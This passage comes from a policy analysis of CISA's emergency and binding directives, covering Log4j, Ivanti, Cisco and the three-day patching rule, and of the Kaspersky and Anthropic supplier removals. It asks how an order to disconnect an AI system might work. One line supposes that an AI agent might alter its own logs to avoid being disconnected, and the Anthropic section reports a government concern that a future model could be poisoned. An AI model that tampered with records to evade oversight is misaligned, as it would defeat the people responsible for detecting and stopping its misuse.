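It also predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in systems for a decade or longer, and called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability". Owners can't update copies they don't know about, and an organization can bring the flaw back by installing old software. Singh and colleagues monitored 209 unused internet addresses in India and were still recording attempts to exploit the flaw in October 2025, nearly four years after its disclosure. Over time, the attempts came from a smaller set of recurring sources and became better disguised. The study recorded attempts rather than break-ins,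 and automated scanning takes little effort, so it can't show how many vulnerable systems are left.

The board was less enthusiastic than CISA about one proposed remedy, the software bill of materials, which is a list of the components in a program. Goldstein had said in January that such lists could ideally let organizations find out automatically whether a flaw affected them. The board spoke to groups representing organizations that already used the lists, and none reported having used them to find vulnerable copies of Log4j. Suppliers filled in the fields differently and often left out version numbers, which made the lists hard for a computer to search.

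The board still thought the idea was worth pursuing. It wanted OMB to make sure agencies invested in automated inventories, and it wanted CISA to work with agencies to map which federal software depends on which components. It also recommended that the government set basic expectations for component lists when it buys software, FedScoop reported. The organizations that coped best knew where they used Log4j before the flaw became public. An agency is unlikely to find this out in the six days CISA allowed.

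### A breach after the deadline

At least one federal agency missed a server, and in February 2022, more than a month after the deadline, attackers used the Log4j flaw to enter the agency's network through it. The unpatched server ran VMware Horizon, which gives staff remote access to their desktops. CISA and the FBI described the breach that November in *Iranian Government-Sponsored APT Actors Compromise Federal Network, Deploy Crypto Miner, Credential Harvester* (2022). A Washington Post report cited by CyberScoop identified the agency as the Merit Systems Protection Board, a small body that hears appeals from federal employees.

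The attackers installed software to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole passwords, created an administrator account for the whole network and reached the domain controller, the machine that manages the network's logins. They set up hidden connections on several machines so they could get back in.

The server faced the internet and a fix or workaround was available, so it was the kind of system CISA had told agencies to deal with first. CISA discovered the intrusion in April, the month it closed the directive, by reviewing past traffic records from its EINSTEIN sensors. A CISA team worked at the agency from mid-June to mid-July. On July 11, while that work was under way, the review board published its finding that it knew of no significant attacks.

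## Ivanti and Cisco, 2024 to 2026: orders that tightened as the threat became clearer

When CISA issued its orders on Ivanti and Cisco equipment, attackers were already exploiting the flaws, and nobody knew how many agencies they had entered. The products sit at the edge of a network and control who can connect and what traffic can pass, so an intruder who takes one over can more easily steal passwords and move further into the network. In January 2024, CISA ordered a stopgap for the Ivanti products, then told agencies 12 days later to disconnect them entirely. Its Cisco orders in 2025 and 2026 gave agencies a day or two to install updates.

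### Ivanti: from a stopgap to disconnection

Ivanti Connect Secure gives staff remote access to their office network, and Ivanti Policy Secure controls which devices may join it. On January 10, 2024, Ivanti disclosed two flaws in these products. One let an attacker bypass the login check, and the other let a logged-in administrator run any command on the device. An attacker who combined them could take over the device from the internet without a password. Ivanti had no permanent fix yet, so it offered a configuration file meant to block the attack, though the file degraded some management features.

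*ED 24-01* (2024), issued on Friday, January 19, gave agencies until 11:59 p.m. on Monday to import that file. They then had to run Ivanti's integrity checker, a tool that looks for signs of tampering, and could keep a device in service if it looked clean. If an agency found evidence of an intrusion, it had to remove the device from its network, copy the drives for investigators and search for the attackers elsewhere.

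This was a reasonable first step, and it fits the rule that CISA must use the least intrusive means. But an agency would disconnect a device only if it found signs of an intruder. On January 31, CISA wrote that some attackers had found ways around both the mitigation and the detection methods, and had moved through networks unnoticed. *Supplemental Direction V1*, published that day, required every agency to disconnect every copy of both products by 11:59 p.m. on Friday, February 2, whether or not it had found signs of an intruder.

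SC Magazine reported that Ivanti released its first patches that same Wednesday, for some versions only, and disclosed another flaw that attackers were already exploiting. CISA could have told agencies running those versions only to patch, but disconnecting was safer because, as with Log4j, patching would not have removed an intruder.

An order about an AI agent could fail in the same way as the first Ivanti order if it required agencies to disconnect the agent only when its logs showed misuse, because an attacker or the agent itself might be able to alter the logs.

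### Conditions for reconnecting a device

CISA set no minimum time offline. An agency could return an Ivanti device to service once it had completed these steps:

1. Export the configuration settings.
2. Reset the device to its factory state.
3. Rebuild it and upgrade to a supported version of the software.
4. Import the settings again.
5. Revoke and replace any certificates, keys and passwords that the device had exposed, including the administrator's password.

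Agencies also had to assume that attackers had compromised the network accounts associated with the device. By March 1, they had to reset the passwords for those accounts twice and cancel the digital tokens that could keep an intruder logged in.

On February 9, after Ivanti reported another flaw, CISA issued a second supplement. Agencies that had already reconnected devices had until the end of Monday, February 12, to install the new update. CISA also told them to assume that a sophisticated attacker might have planted code that could survive a factory reset and lie dormant for any length of time.

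A factory reset was still one of the conditions for reconnecting. CISA described continued use of the products as a "significant risk" but let agencies take it. If CISA took its own warning seriously, the conditions were too loose, but a stricter rule might have kept agencies' remote-access systems offline indefinitely, because nobody could be certain that a device was clean.

### The breach at CISA

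The attackers also broke into CISA itself. From January 23 to 26, they targeted its Chemical Security Assessment Tool, which holds security information about chemical facilities, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. The activity began just after the mitigation deadline and ended five days before the order to disconnect. Either the device lacked the mitigation or the attackers got past it, and the second would match CISA's warning about workarounds.

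The intruder used a web shell, a small program for controlling a server through a web page, several times over two days. TechTarget's *CISA discloses breach of Chemical Security Assessment Tool* quotes a statement that CISA's investigators found no sign that the intruder had gone beyond the Ivanti device or taken data from the chemical security system. The damage seems to have been limited, but CISA, which had chosen the stopgap, had an intruder on one of its own devices within a day of the deadline. That is fairly strong evidence that the first order was too weak.

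### Cisco firewalls: updates that did not remove the intruder

By September 2025, CISA was setting much shorter deadlines. Attackers were exploiting two flaws in Cisco's Adaptive Security Appliances (ASA), a line of firewalls, and altering the memory that a device reads at startup so that their code survived reboots and software upgrades. CISA (2025) cited the "alarming ease" with which attackers could break in and keep their access.

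*ED 25-03*, issued on September 25, gave agencies until the end of the next day to copy the working memory of every public-facing ASA hardware device and send it in for analysis. Updates were due by the same deadline. If the analysis found an intruder, the agency had to disconnect the device immediately but leave it powered on. If a device was clean but Cisco would stop supporting it by September 30, the agency had to disconnect it permanently. An agency with a mission-critical need could keep such a device longer if it installed the latest updates and told CISA how it planned to retire the device.

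Seven weeks later, CISA found that agencies had reported devices as "patched" when the version they had installed was still vulnerable, and that attackers were exploiting such versions inside agencies. The Record's *Federal agencies not fully patching vulnerable Cisco devices* also described attempts in October to scan or exploit 12 internet addresses that federal agencies used. Some agencies had been unable to find the latest software for their devices, according to SecurityWeek, so CISA published a list of minimum safe versions. It should probably have done so in September, because a one-day deadline leaves little time to work out which update is the right one.

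Even the correct update did not always remove the attackers. Through its monitoring program, CISA noticed suspicious connections on one agency's Cisco Firepower device, a related model running ASA software. It found malware called FIRESTARTER, which the attackers had installed before September 25, 2025. The Record (2026) reported that they used it in March 2026 to get back in without exploiting the original flaws again. They had also used agency accounts that were no longer active. Cisco (2026) confirmed that the attackers' foothold survived an upgrade to the versions released in September 2025.

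CISA had been less worried about Firepower in the September order. It required memory copies only from ASA hardware, and it noted that Firepower's startup check would detect the tampering known at the time. But the attackers had hidden FIRESTARTER in a different part of the system.

CISA tightened the order on April 23, 2026. Agencies had to check for the malware by midnight the next day and list all their Firepower devices by May 1. If CISA confirmed an infection, it might tell the agency to unplug the device, but agencies were not to do this on their own. FedRAMP (2026) instead told cloud companies with affected devices to unplug them by April 29, because a reboot would not remove the malware. It recommended but did not require collecting logs first, so some companies may have destroyed evidence that CISA wanted agencies to keep.

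### Cisco SD-WAN: an inventory in one day and updates in two

CISA issued Emergency Directive 26-03 on Wednesday, February 25, 2026, for Cisco's SD-WAN systems, which manage the connections between an organization's sites. Agencies had to report an initial inventory by 11:59 p.m. on Thursday and install updates for two flaws by 5 p.m. on Friday (MeriTalk, 2026). They also had to collect logs and snapshots of their virtual machines and look for signs of an intrusion (Jamison, *CISA Orders Federal Agencies to Mitigate Critical Cisco SD-WAN Threats*, 2026). Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting director, said the flaws were so easy to exploit that agencies had to act at once. He also complained that frontline cybersecurity staff were working without pay.

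FedRAMP emailed every cloud company in its marketplace at about 6 p.m. that Wednesday, which left them 47 hours to respond. The notice, *Emergency Directive 26-03 Mitigate Vulnerabilities in Cisco-SD WAN Systems* (2026), began by saying that this was a real emergency, not a test. Each company had to look for affected systems, update any it found and report to FedRAMP by the same Friday deadline as the agencies. Companies with no affected systems still had to submit the form.

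CISA still had to add to this order on March 11, when it required further actions and told agencies to report on the logs they had sent to its central store (CISA, 2026). It also turned its advice on searching for intruders into specific instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Issues Emergency Directive Over Exploited Cisco SD-WAN Flaws* reports that Bobby Kuzma of the security company ProCircular thought the original demand for evidence showed that CISA was still trying to find out how far the attackers had got.

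### Starting lightly or setting short deadlines

The SD-WAN order's deadline for a protective step was only about a day shorter than the first Ivanti order's, although the SD-WAN order looks stricter. Agencies had three days to import Ivanti's file and two to install Cisco's updates. Under both orders, they could keep a device in service if they found no intruder. The main difference was that Cisco had updates ready and Ivanti did not.

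Starting with the lighter measure makes sense when disconnection would do a lot of harm and agencies can tell which devices are infected. In the Ivanti case, they couldn't reliably tell. CISA took 12 days to switch to a measure that didn't depend on detection, and agencies then had two days to carry it out. A very short deadline gives attackers less time, but the Cisco firewall case shows that staff in a hurry can install the wrong version and believe they have finished. A short deadline also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside.

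The Cisco orders improved on the Ivanti one by requiring agencies to collect evidence early. Under the first Ivanti order, an agency had to copy a device's drives only after finding signs of a compromise. For the ASA firewalls, agencies had to copy the memory of every public-facing hardware device, including those that seemed clean. Investigators can go back to these copies once they learn what to look for, which is valuable when nobody yet knows what the attackers can do.

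CISA has also acted before seeing how attackers would use what they had stolen. In October 2025, between the two Cisco orders, it issued Emergency Directive 26-01 after a state-linked attacker stole source code and information about vulnerabilities from F5, another maker of network equipment. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) quoted CISA's reasoning that access to the code could give the attacker a technical advantage. The theft of an AI model's code or weights (the numbers that determine its behavior) might justify an early order for a similar reason.

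For an AI system, the best approach would probably combine parts of these orders. CISA could first require copies of the logs, then set a short deadline for the lighter fix, and state in advance what would trigger a government-wide disconnection. The first Ivanti order specified when each agency had to remove its own device, but it set no condition for removing all of them.

### Compliance and the cost of disconnection

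CISA doesn't appear to have published how many agencies met any of these deadlines. It promised to send status reports on the Ivanti and firewall orders to the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB and the National Cyber Director. The best public evidence, the discovery in November 2025 that some "patched" firewalls were still vulnerable, suggests that agencies' own reports overstate compliance. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that more than 75% of civilian agencies missed the deadline in a standing directive on cloud security. It would therefore be surprising if nearly all of them had met deadlines of a day or two.

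There is even less evidence on how much service agencies lost. CISA took two of its own systems offline after the Ivanti breach, and a spokesperson said there was "no operational impact at this time", according to The Record's *CISA forced to take two systems offline last month after Ivanti compromise*. That is one agency's description of its own breach, and it is weak evidence of the effect on an agency whose staff relied on Ivanti to work remotely. The exception for mission-critical firewalls suggests that CISA expected some disconnections to be too disruptive. Without better figures, it is hard to judge whether two days was a reasonable deadline for Ivanti, or to predict how much a similar order on a widely used AI system would disrupt agencies' work.

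### After March 2026

CISA seems to have issued no new emergency directive between March and early December 2026. Instead, it updated the two Cisco orders and set short deadlines for patching new flaws.

In May, Cisco released a patch for another SD-WAN flaw with the maximum severity score. The security company Rapid7 had found the flaw in March while studying one of those behind the February order. CISA gave agencies three days to install the patch and told them to follow the guidance from that order again, according to The Record's *CISA orders all federal agencies to patch exploited bug*. CISA no longer needed an emergency directive to set a deadline that short, and in October it again gave agencies only days to fix critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used for many websites, as Federal News Network reported in *CISA gives agencies days to patch critical PHP bugs* (2026).

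## The three-day patching rule of 2026 and agencies' record of compliance

On June 10, 2026, CISA issued Binding Operational Directive (BOD) 26-04, which made its occasional short deadlines a general rule. The directive requires agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within three calendar days, and often to check whether an attacker has already used them. The new deadlines become compulsory on December 7, 2026. Most agencies missed the deadline in an earlier standing directive, and CISA cannot punish them for doing so, so agencies could also miss the deadline in an order about an AI system.

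### Why CISA shortened its deadlines

CISA adopted the three-day rule mainly because of AI. It warned in the directive, reproduced in Red Sky Alliance's *Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*, that attackers' use of AI may leave agencies less time between a patch's release and the first attacks. Chris Butera, CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, told reporters that defenders could not afford "to take weeks to patch systems that can be autonomously exploited", according to AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies*.

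Defenders were also getting slower. Butera and a colleague cited Verizon figures, quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. In 2025, organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog, down from 38% the year before, and the median time for a full fix rose to 43 days. These figures cover organizations in general, not federal agencies specifically.

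By November, CISA had responded to "numerous incidents" involving tools that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack, according to its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). The victims included civilian federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not tell Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, how many federal agencies were affected. Greig also reported that Canadian officials had dealt with attacks that went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours.

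According to the alert, the tools exploit the same vulnerabilities as before, but faster and against more organizations. Patching should therefore still work, and CISA referred readers to BOD 26-04. The three-day deadline is much longer than three hours, but the two aren't directly comparable because an attacker may first need days to turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working attack. Once the attack works, however, an agency that is still unpatched on the second day of its deadline is an easy target.

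### From the executive order to the directive

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Section 2(c) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA's director, 30 days to release binding operational directives and other guidance. These were meant to speed up the defense of civilian federal systems, expand programs for AI-enabled defensive tools, and help agencies and others get access to cybersecurity tools, including advanced AI models.

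CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days later. It had probably been working on the directive for some time, because Butera said it had already discussed the new deadlines with several agencies. The president had asked for faster defense in general terms, and CISA chose the three-day deadline. The directive covers only the first of the order's three aims.

Section 2(c) covers AI as a tool for attackers and defenders. It does not call for a CISA directive on what agencies should do if their own AI systems go wrong, and BOD 26-04 contains no rule on this.

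### Four criteria and five deadlines

BOD 26-04 replaced two older directives. BOD 22-01 created the catalog in 2021 and, according to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), gave agencies 14 days to fix newer flaws and six months to fix older ones. CISA's *BOD 19-02*, a 2019 rule on internet-facing systems, had itself replaced the first directive of 2015.

The deadline for each flaw now depends on four criteria:

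- Strangers can reach the affected machine over the internet or another public network.
- The flaw is in the catalog, so CISA knows of attempts to exploit it.
- An attacker could automate every step needed to exploit it.
- An attacker who exploited it would gain total control of the software. A flaw that reliably reveals login credentials also counts, but one that only lets an attacker knock a service offline does not.

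CISA publishes its answers on the last three for every flaw that has a CVE number, the identifier used in the main public database of software flaws. Agencies work out the first themselves because it depends on how they set up their networks. If any check finds that a machine is reachable, the agency must treat it as exposed.

The directive sets a deadline for each of the 16 possible combinations. InfusionPoints' *CISA BOD 26-04* lists them all, and they reduce to five groups:

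| Criteria the flaw meets | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Three or four, including the catalog and total control | 3 days, with a forensic triage |
| Any other three | 3 days |
| Any two except automation with total control, or the catalog alone | 14 days |
| Automation with total control, exposure alone, or automation alone | 60 days |
| Total control alone, or none | Next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild |

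This matches Butera's summary that flaws meeting three or more criteria need a patch within three days.

The patching period starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog or when the agency finds it on a machine and records it in the government's monitoring dashboard, whichever comes first. The agency may get more time if it takes the machine off the internet, or less if CISA later adds the flaw to the catalog. It can also meet the deadline by retiring the system.

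A forensic triage is a quick investigation of whether an attacker has already got in. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* describes the schedule that CISA's accompanying guidance recommends for it. In the first two hours after a flaw enters the catalog, an agency works out whether the three-day rule applies and sets up communications that an intruder could not read. Within 24 hours it copies data that would be lost when the power goes off, then patches and starts to contain the affected systems. It spends the second day looking for signs of an intruder and has a report ready by the end of the third day.

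That schedule addresses the lack of backup communications during the SolarWinds response and the late copying of evidence under the first Ivanti order. It would also be a sensible starting point for agencies handling a hijacked AI agent.

*CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, points out that the three-day rule does not deal with flaws without a patch or attacks that begin before CISA updates the catalog. An agency could disconnect the product, but CISA would probably still need an emergency directive to tell every agency to do so, as it did with Ivanti. The rule also relies on CVE numbers, which a flaw in the software that runs an AI model could have, but a model's tendency to ignore its instructions normally would not.

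### The PHP flaws as a worked example

Two PHP flaws made public in October 2026 show how the criteria work. According to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026), they let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, and they affected every PHP installation that handled web requests. Fixed versions were available by October 21.

An agency's public website that runs on PHP is exposed because strangers can reach it. An attacker who can run any code on the server probably has total control. The attacker could probably also automate every step, because the attack needed no password, though this is harder to judge because a working attack was difficult to write. The flaws were not yet in the catalog, so they met three criteria, and under the December rules the agency would have three days to patch. If it had found and recorded the flaws on Wednesday, October 21, its deadline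 would have been that Saturday.

CISA added the flaws to the catalog on the evening of Monday, October 26. They then met all four criteria, so the agency would also need to do a forensic triage. Taking the website off the internet before Monday would have extended the deadline from three days to 60. Doing so afterward would not have extended it, because the flaws would still meet the other three criteria.

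If an attacker could not automate every step, the agency would have had 14 days to patch while the flaw was unlisted, and three days with a triage once it was listed. For an internal server, the agency would have had 14 days even after the listing.

The flaws also illustrate what worries CISA about AI. Researchers had found them two years earlier, but the foundation that maintains PHP decided that attackers could not exploit them in practice and released no fix, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *美国CISA确认黑客已利用PHP高危漏洞进行攻击，要求联邦民事机构3日内完成系统修复* (2026). In 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an AI model to find a way to exploit them.

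### What happened in October

The December deadlines did not yet apply, but CISA could already set a date for each flaw in its catalog. It gave agencies until October 29, three days after the listing, to fix the PHP flaw. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that it was unclear how many federal systems used PHP. CISA told organizations to list every system running PHP, install the patch, and take systems offline if they could not update them immediately. As with the Log4j order, agencies had to find the software before they could fix it.

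Reports differed on how urgent the danger was. The headline of one, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026), says that attacks had succeeded. Greig reported the same day that there had been thousands of failed attempts but none confirmed to have succeeded, and that two security companies had retracted their announcements of successful attacks. CISA's listing doesn't show whether any attack succeeded, because CISA's definition of "active exploitation" includes failed attempts. The deadline was reasonable either way, since by Sunday several experts had worked out how to exploit the flaws.

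The episode was an inconclusive test of the three-day rule because CISA does not appear to have published how many agencies met the deadline. Agencies also had an advantage, since the patch had been out for five days when the three-day period began. The best available figure covers PHP users worldwide. The company Censys counted 42 million internet-facing PHP services, and their owners had patched more than 10 million in the first week. Most of those owners had no federal deadline, so their progress is weak evidence of how agencies did.

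### How often agencies will have only three days

CISA tested the criteria on one large civilian agency before issuing the directive. Only 1% of "vulnerability instances" fell into the three-day group, while more than 60% could wait until the next system upgrade, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems*. An instance is one flaw on one machine, so an agency with a million instances would have 10,000 to fix under the three-day deadline, though not all at once. The 1% figure comes from a single agency, and CISA calculated it before attackers had made much use of the AI tools described in its November alert.

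Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's vulnerability response section, expects three-day deadlines to become frequent. In a post for the security company runZero, he and a colleague wrote that agencies usually had two or three weeks under the old directive, but that CISA had already set three-day deadlines for 31 flaws by June 10. Beardsley wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could keep up such a pace today. The Wiley Rein alert called the timelines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic". Butera answered that CISA had chosen three days over 24 hours because agencies could manage it.

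The biggest risk may be in the 60% of flaws that agencies can defer. Two years ago, a flaw that nobody could exploit seemed safe to leave, and the PHP flaws appeared to be of that kind. The directive shortens the deadline when CISA changes its assessment, and it requires CISA to review the timelines every year. But these measures only help if CISA learns of a new attack before attackers use it. Deferral is still the right policy because agencies cannot fix everything at once.

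### The audit of the cloud directive

The best evidence on whether agencies follow standing directives comes from an audit of BOD 25-01 that the DHS inspector general published in September 2026 (OIG-26-30). CISA issued that directive in December 2024 to make agencies adopt secure settings for cloud-based business software. The required settings included multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and a block on outdated login methods.

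Agencies had until June 2025 to put every mandatory setting in place. According to Starks, 88 of the 102 agencies, or 86%, had not done so. In February 2026, 78 agencies, or 76%, still had not. The inspector general concluded that compliance "had not improved", which is slightly harsh because the number of fully compliant agencies had risen from 14 to 24, but that was still very slow progress eight months after the deadline.

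The audit counted an agency that missed one setting as non-compliant, just like an agency that had ignored the whole directive. The figures therefore show that most agencies had not fully complied, which matters because an attacker may need only one missing setting, but they don't show that most agencies did nothing.

### What is known about emergency directives

The audit did not cover emergency directives, but agencies probably comply with them better than with the cloud settings. An emergency directive usually concerns a single product that attackers are already exploiting, and an agency head is likely to take it more seriously than a long list of settings. Disconnecting a machine is also simpler than changing how thousands of employees log in. However, an emergency directive may give agencies only two days, while they had about six months for the cloud settings.

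There is little direct evidence of agencies' compliance, and most of it comes from CISA. When CISA said that agencies had disconnected Orion within 72 hours, it was relying on their own reports. Its statement on closing ten emergency directives in January 2026 doesn't give a compliance rate, because it covered both work that agencies had finished and work that had moved under BOD 22-01. CISA revoked BOD 22-01 five months later, so any unfixed flaws now come under BOD 26-04.

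The server missed after the Log4j deadline and the Cisco firewalls wrongly reported as patched are only two cases, but they suggest that CISA should check agencies' reports against its own scans. Such checks would be just as important after an order to disconnect an AI system.

### Who can enforce a directive

The inspector general concluded from the cloud audit that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation" of its standing directives. Its emergency directives have the same weakness. BOD 22-01 required agencies to report their progress but did not penalize those that missed a deadline, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*.

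OMB's powers over agencies' funding and technology are stronger but poorly suited to an emergency. A budget cut takes months and could leave an agency with even less money to fix its systems. Taking control of an agency's technology would be faster, but OMB would need people who could run it. The president, who can dismiss most agency heads, has the most direct influence over them.

CISA relies mostly on monitoring agencies. Under BOD 26-04, agencies must let it scan their internet-facing systems and must report on their security flaws, either automatically through the dashboard or in a file every seven days. By the end of each fiscal year, CISA must tell the Secretary of Homeland Security, OMB and the National Cyber Director which problems remain. An annual report is too slow to enforce a three-day deadline, so enforcement depends largely on whether CISA calls agencies as soon as the dashboard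 shows they are late.

Cloud companies face a tougher penalty than agencies do. BOD 26-04 does not bind contractors unless their contracts say so, but it directs agencies to review those contracts and to work through FedRAMP for certified cloud services. In response, FedRAMP (2026) moved up its own rules on fixing flaws from June 2027 to December 7, 2026. It also requires companies to assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence to the contrary. Companies that need more time can keep their certification under a corrective plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it. A supplier of hosted AI models that depended on its certification would therefore have a strong commercial reason to comply that agencies don't have.

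### Whether CISA has the staff

CISA has taken on this work while recovering from staffing cuts. *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes an October 2026 strategy under which the agency will spend a year reviewing its capabilities and reporting progress as it rebuilds. AFCEA noted that the agencies responsible for patching have also lost staff and money under the Trump administration.

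Under BOD 26-04, CISA has to keep the catalog current and answer three questions about every numbered flaw, at a time when AI is helping researchers find more of them. Butera also said CISA could help agencies analyze the evidence from a forensic triage. That is realistic for a few agencies, but it would be much harder if a widely used product failed and dozens of agencies asked for help in the same three days. Those agencies might also struggle to hire outside investigators, since incident response firms told Reuters in November that they were seeing 30% to 100% more breaches than a year earlier.

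## Kaspersky in 2017 and Anthropic in 2026: removing a supplier from government

The orders on SolarWinds, Log4j, Ivanti and Cisco each dealt with a particular flaw or a tampered product. The government has also removed suppliers because officials did not trust them, even though there was no flaw to patch. In 2017 DHS told civilian agencies to remove the software of Kaspersky Lab, an antivirus company based in Moscow. In February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the products of Anthropic, the American developer of the AI model Claude. CISA did not issue that order, but it is probably the closest the government has come to switching off an AI model across all its agencies at once.

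### Kaspersky: find, plan, then remove

Elaine Duke, then Acting Secretary of Homeland Security, issued Binding Operational Directive 17-01 on September 13, 2017. Judge Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, lists three concerns that a DHS official explained to Congress that November:

- Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence and other government officials.
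- Russian law let intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept data crossing Russian networks.
- Antivirus software has broad access to the computers it protects, so an attacker who took it over could do serious damage.

None of these is a flaw in the software, and DHS did not have to prove that Kaspersky had done anything wrong. One expert told Congress that Russia could exploit the products even without the company's cooperation. Such general concerns were enough to justify a binding operational directive, but probably not an emergency directive.

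CISA's *BOD 17-01* gives the three stages:

1. Within 30 days, agencies had to find every Kaspersky-branded product, count the affected machines and explain how they had searched.
2. Within 60 days, they had to send DHS a removal plan covering costs, contracts, possible replacements and any security functions they would lose.
3. At 90 days, they had to start removing the products unless DHS told them otherwise, and then report every 30 days until they had finished.

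The planning stage made sense because an agency that simply deleted its antivirus software could have ended up less safe. DHS set no date for finishing the work. Its order also left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products, and a similar omission would be a serious gap in an order about an AI model.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) recognized that the directive could hurt Kaspersky's business, and its *Notification of Issuance of Binding Operational Directive 17-01* (2017) gave the company, and any other business directly affected, a chance to answer DHS's concerns or propose ways to reduce the risk. Written replies were due by November 3 (Federal Register, 2017). The Secretary's decision was due by December 13, about when agencies had to start removing the software. Kaspersky could therefore respond before it lost most of its federal business, but only after DHS had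 publicly named it as a risk.

### The statutory ban and the 2018 ruling

Congress then banned all federal use of Kaspersky hardware, software and services from October 1, 2018. The ban was in Section 1634 of the annual defense act, which the president signed in mid-December 2017. It applied to national security systems and to products that Kaspersky had only partly developed, neither of which the directive covered.

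Kaspersky filed two lawsuits. One challenged the directive under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. In the other, it argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named person or company without a trial. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both on November 30, 2018.

Tatel, writing for the court, found that Congress had meant to protect federal computers and not to punish Kaspersky. The government had stopped only its own use of the products, which he compared to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". Congress did not have to wait for an attack before acting. Kaspersky had suggested debarment, the usual procedure for keeping a company from winning new federal contracts, but Tatel pointed out that this would have left in place the software agencies had already bought.

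The suit against the directive failed because Kaspersky would still have faced the broader statutory ban if the court had struck the directive down. The appeals court therefore never decided whether DHS had enough evidence or had treated the company fairly. The directive is a good practical model for removing a supplier, but the ruling leaves largely open whether DHS could do the same again without support from Congress.

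### No duty to warn a company first

Kaspersky had also complained that DHS should have heard from it before issuing the directive, SecurityWeek reported. In December 2019 Congress added subsection (j) to section 3553 of the U.S. Code. Under that subsection, nothing in section 3553 requires the Secretary to notify a private entity before issuing a binding operational directive. The wording looks like a response to Kaspersky's complaint, though it names no company.

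The rule makes sense for security because a company that learns of a directive in advance could warn an attacker, or an attacker inside the company's network could read the notice. DHS can still choose to consult a supplier, as it did after issuing the 2017 directive.

Subsection (j) does not mention emergency directives, which have their own rule on notice to third parties. It also interprets only section 3553, so it cannot remove any constitutional right to notice that a company has, a limit that became more important in 2026.

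### The dispute over Claude

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The company's contract terms for the Defense Department had always prohibited two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. In fall 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what followed.

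On February 24, 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to comply.

The government's main argument was that a private company should not have a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, wrote a four-page memo justifying the designation. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation, and that the department could not see what was hidden inside the model. He said Anthropic had expected the department to call for permission in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, and that the company had grown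 increasingly hostile in the press.

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to cover. It had offered to help the department move to another supplier. It also said that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and that the department tested each new version before using it. The two limits were contract terms that Anthropic could not enforce technically.

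During the lawsuit, the government stopped relying on the possibility of a remote shutdown and argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version of Claude. That concern is harder to dismiss, because nobody can fully inspect a large AI model. A supplier that objects to some uses may also have more reason than its competitors to build that objection into its next model. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models, and it had no specific evidence that Anthropic planned sabotage.

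### What agencies had to stop using

Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions on social media on February 27. Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* that neither man cited any legal authority. The formal designations came the following week.

| Date | Measure | What it covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Trump's directive | All use of Anthropic's technology by federal agencies | Immediately, or six months for agencies such as the Defense Department |
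| February 27 | Hegseth's directive | Any business between military contractors and Anthropic | Immediately |
| March 3 | Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Defense Department purchases for national security systems | Immediately |
| March 3 | Designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Other purchases covered by a 2018 supply-chain law | Immediately |
| March 5 | Memo from the department's chief information officer | Anthropic products on all Defense Department systems and networks | 180 days, which ended on September 1 |

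Hegseth's order to contractors was the broadest of these measures. Read literally, it would have stopped a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its accounts. The government later conceded that he had no legal power to issue it. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers also told the court that the section 3252 designation did not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the department.

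### How far removal got

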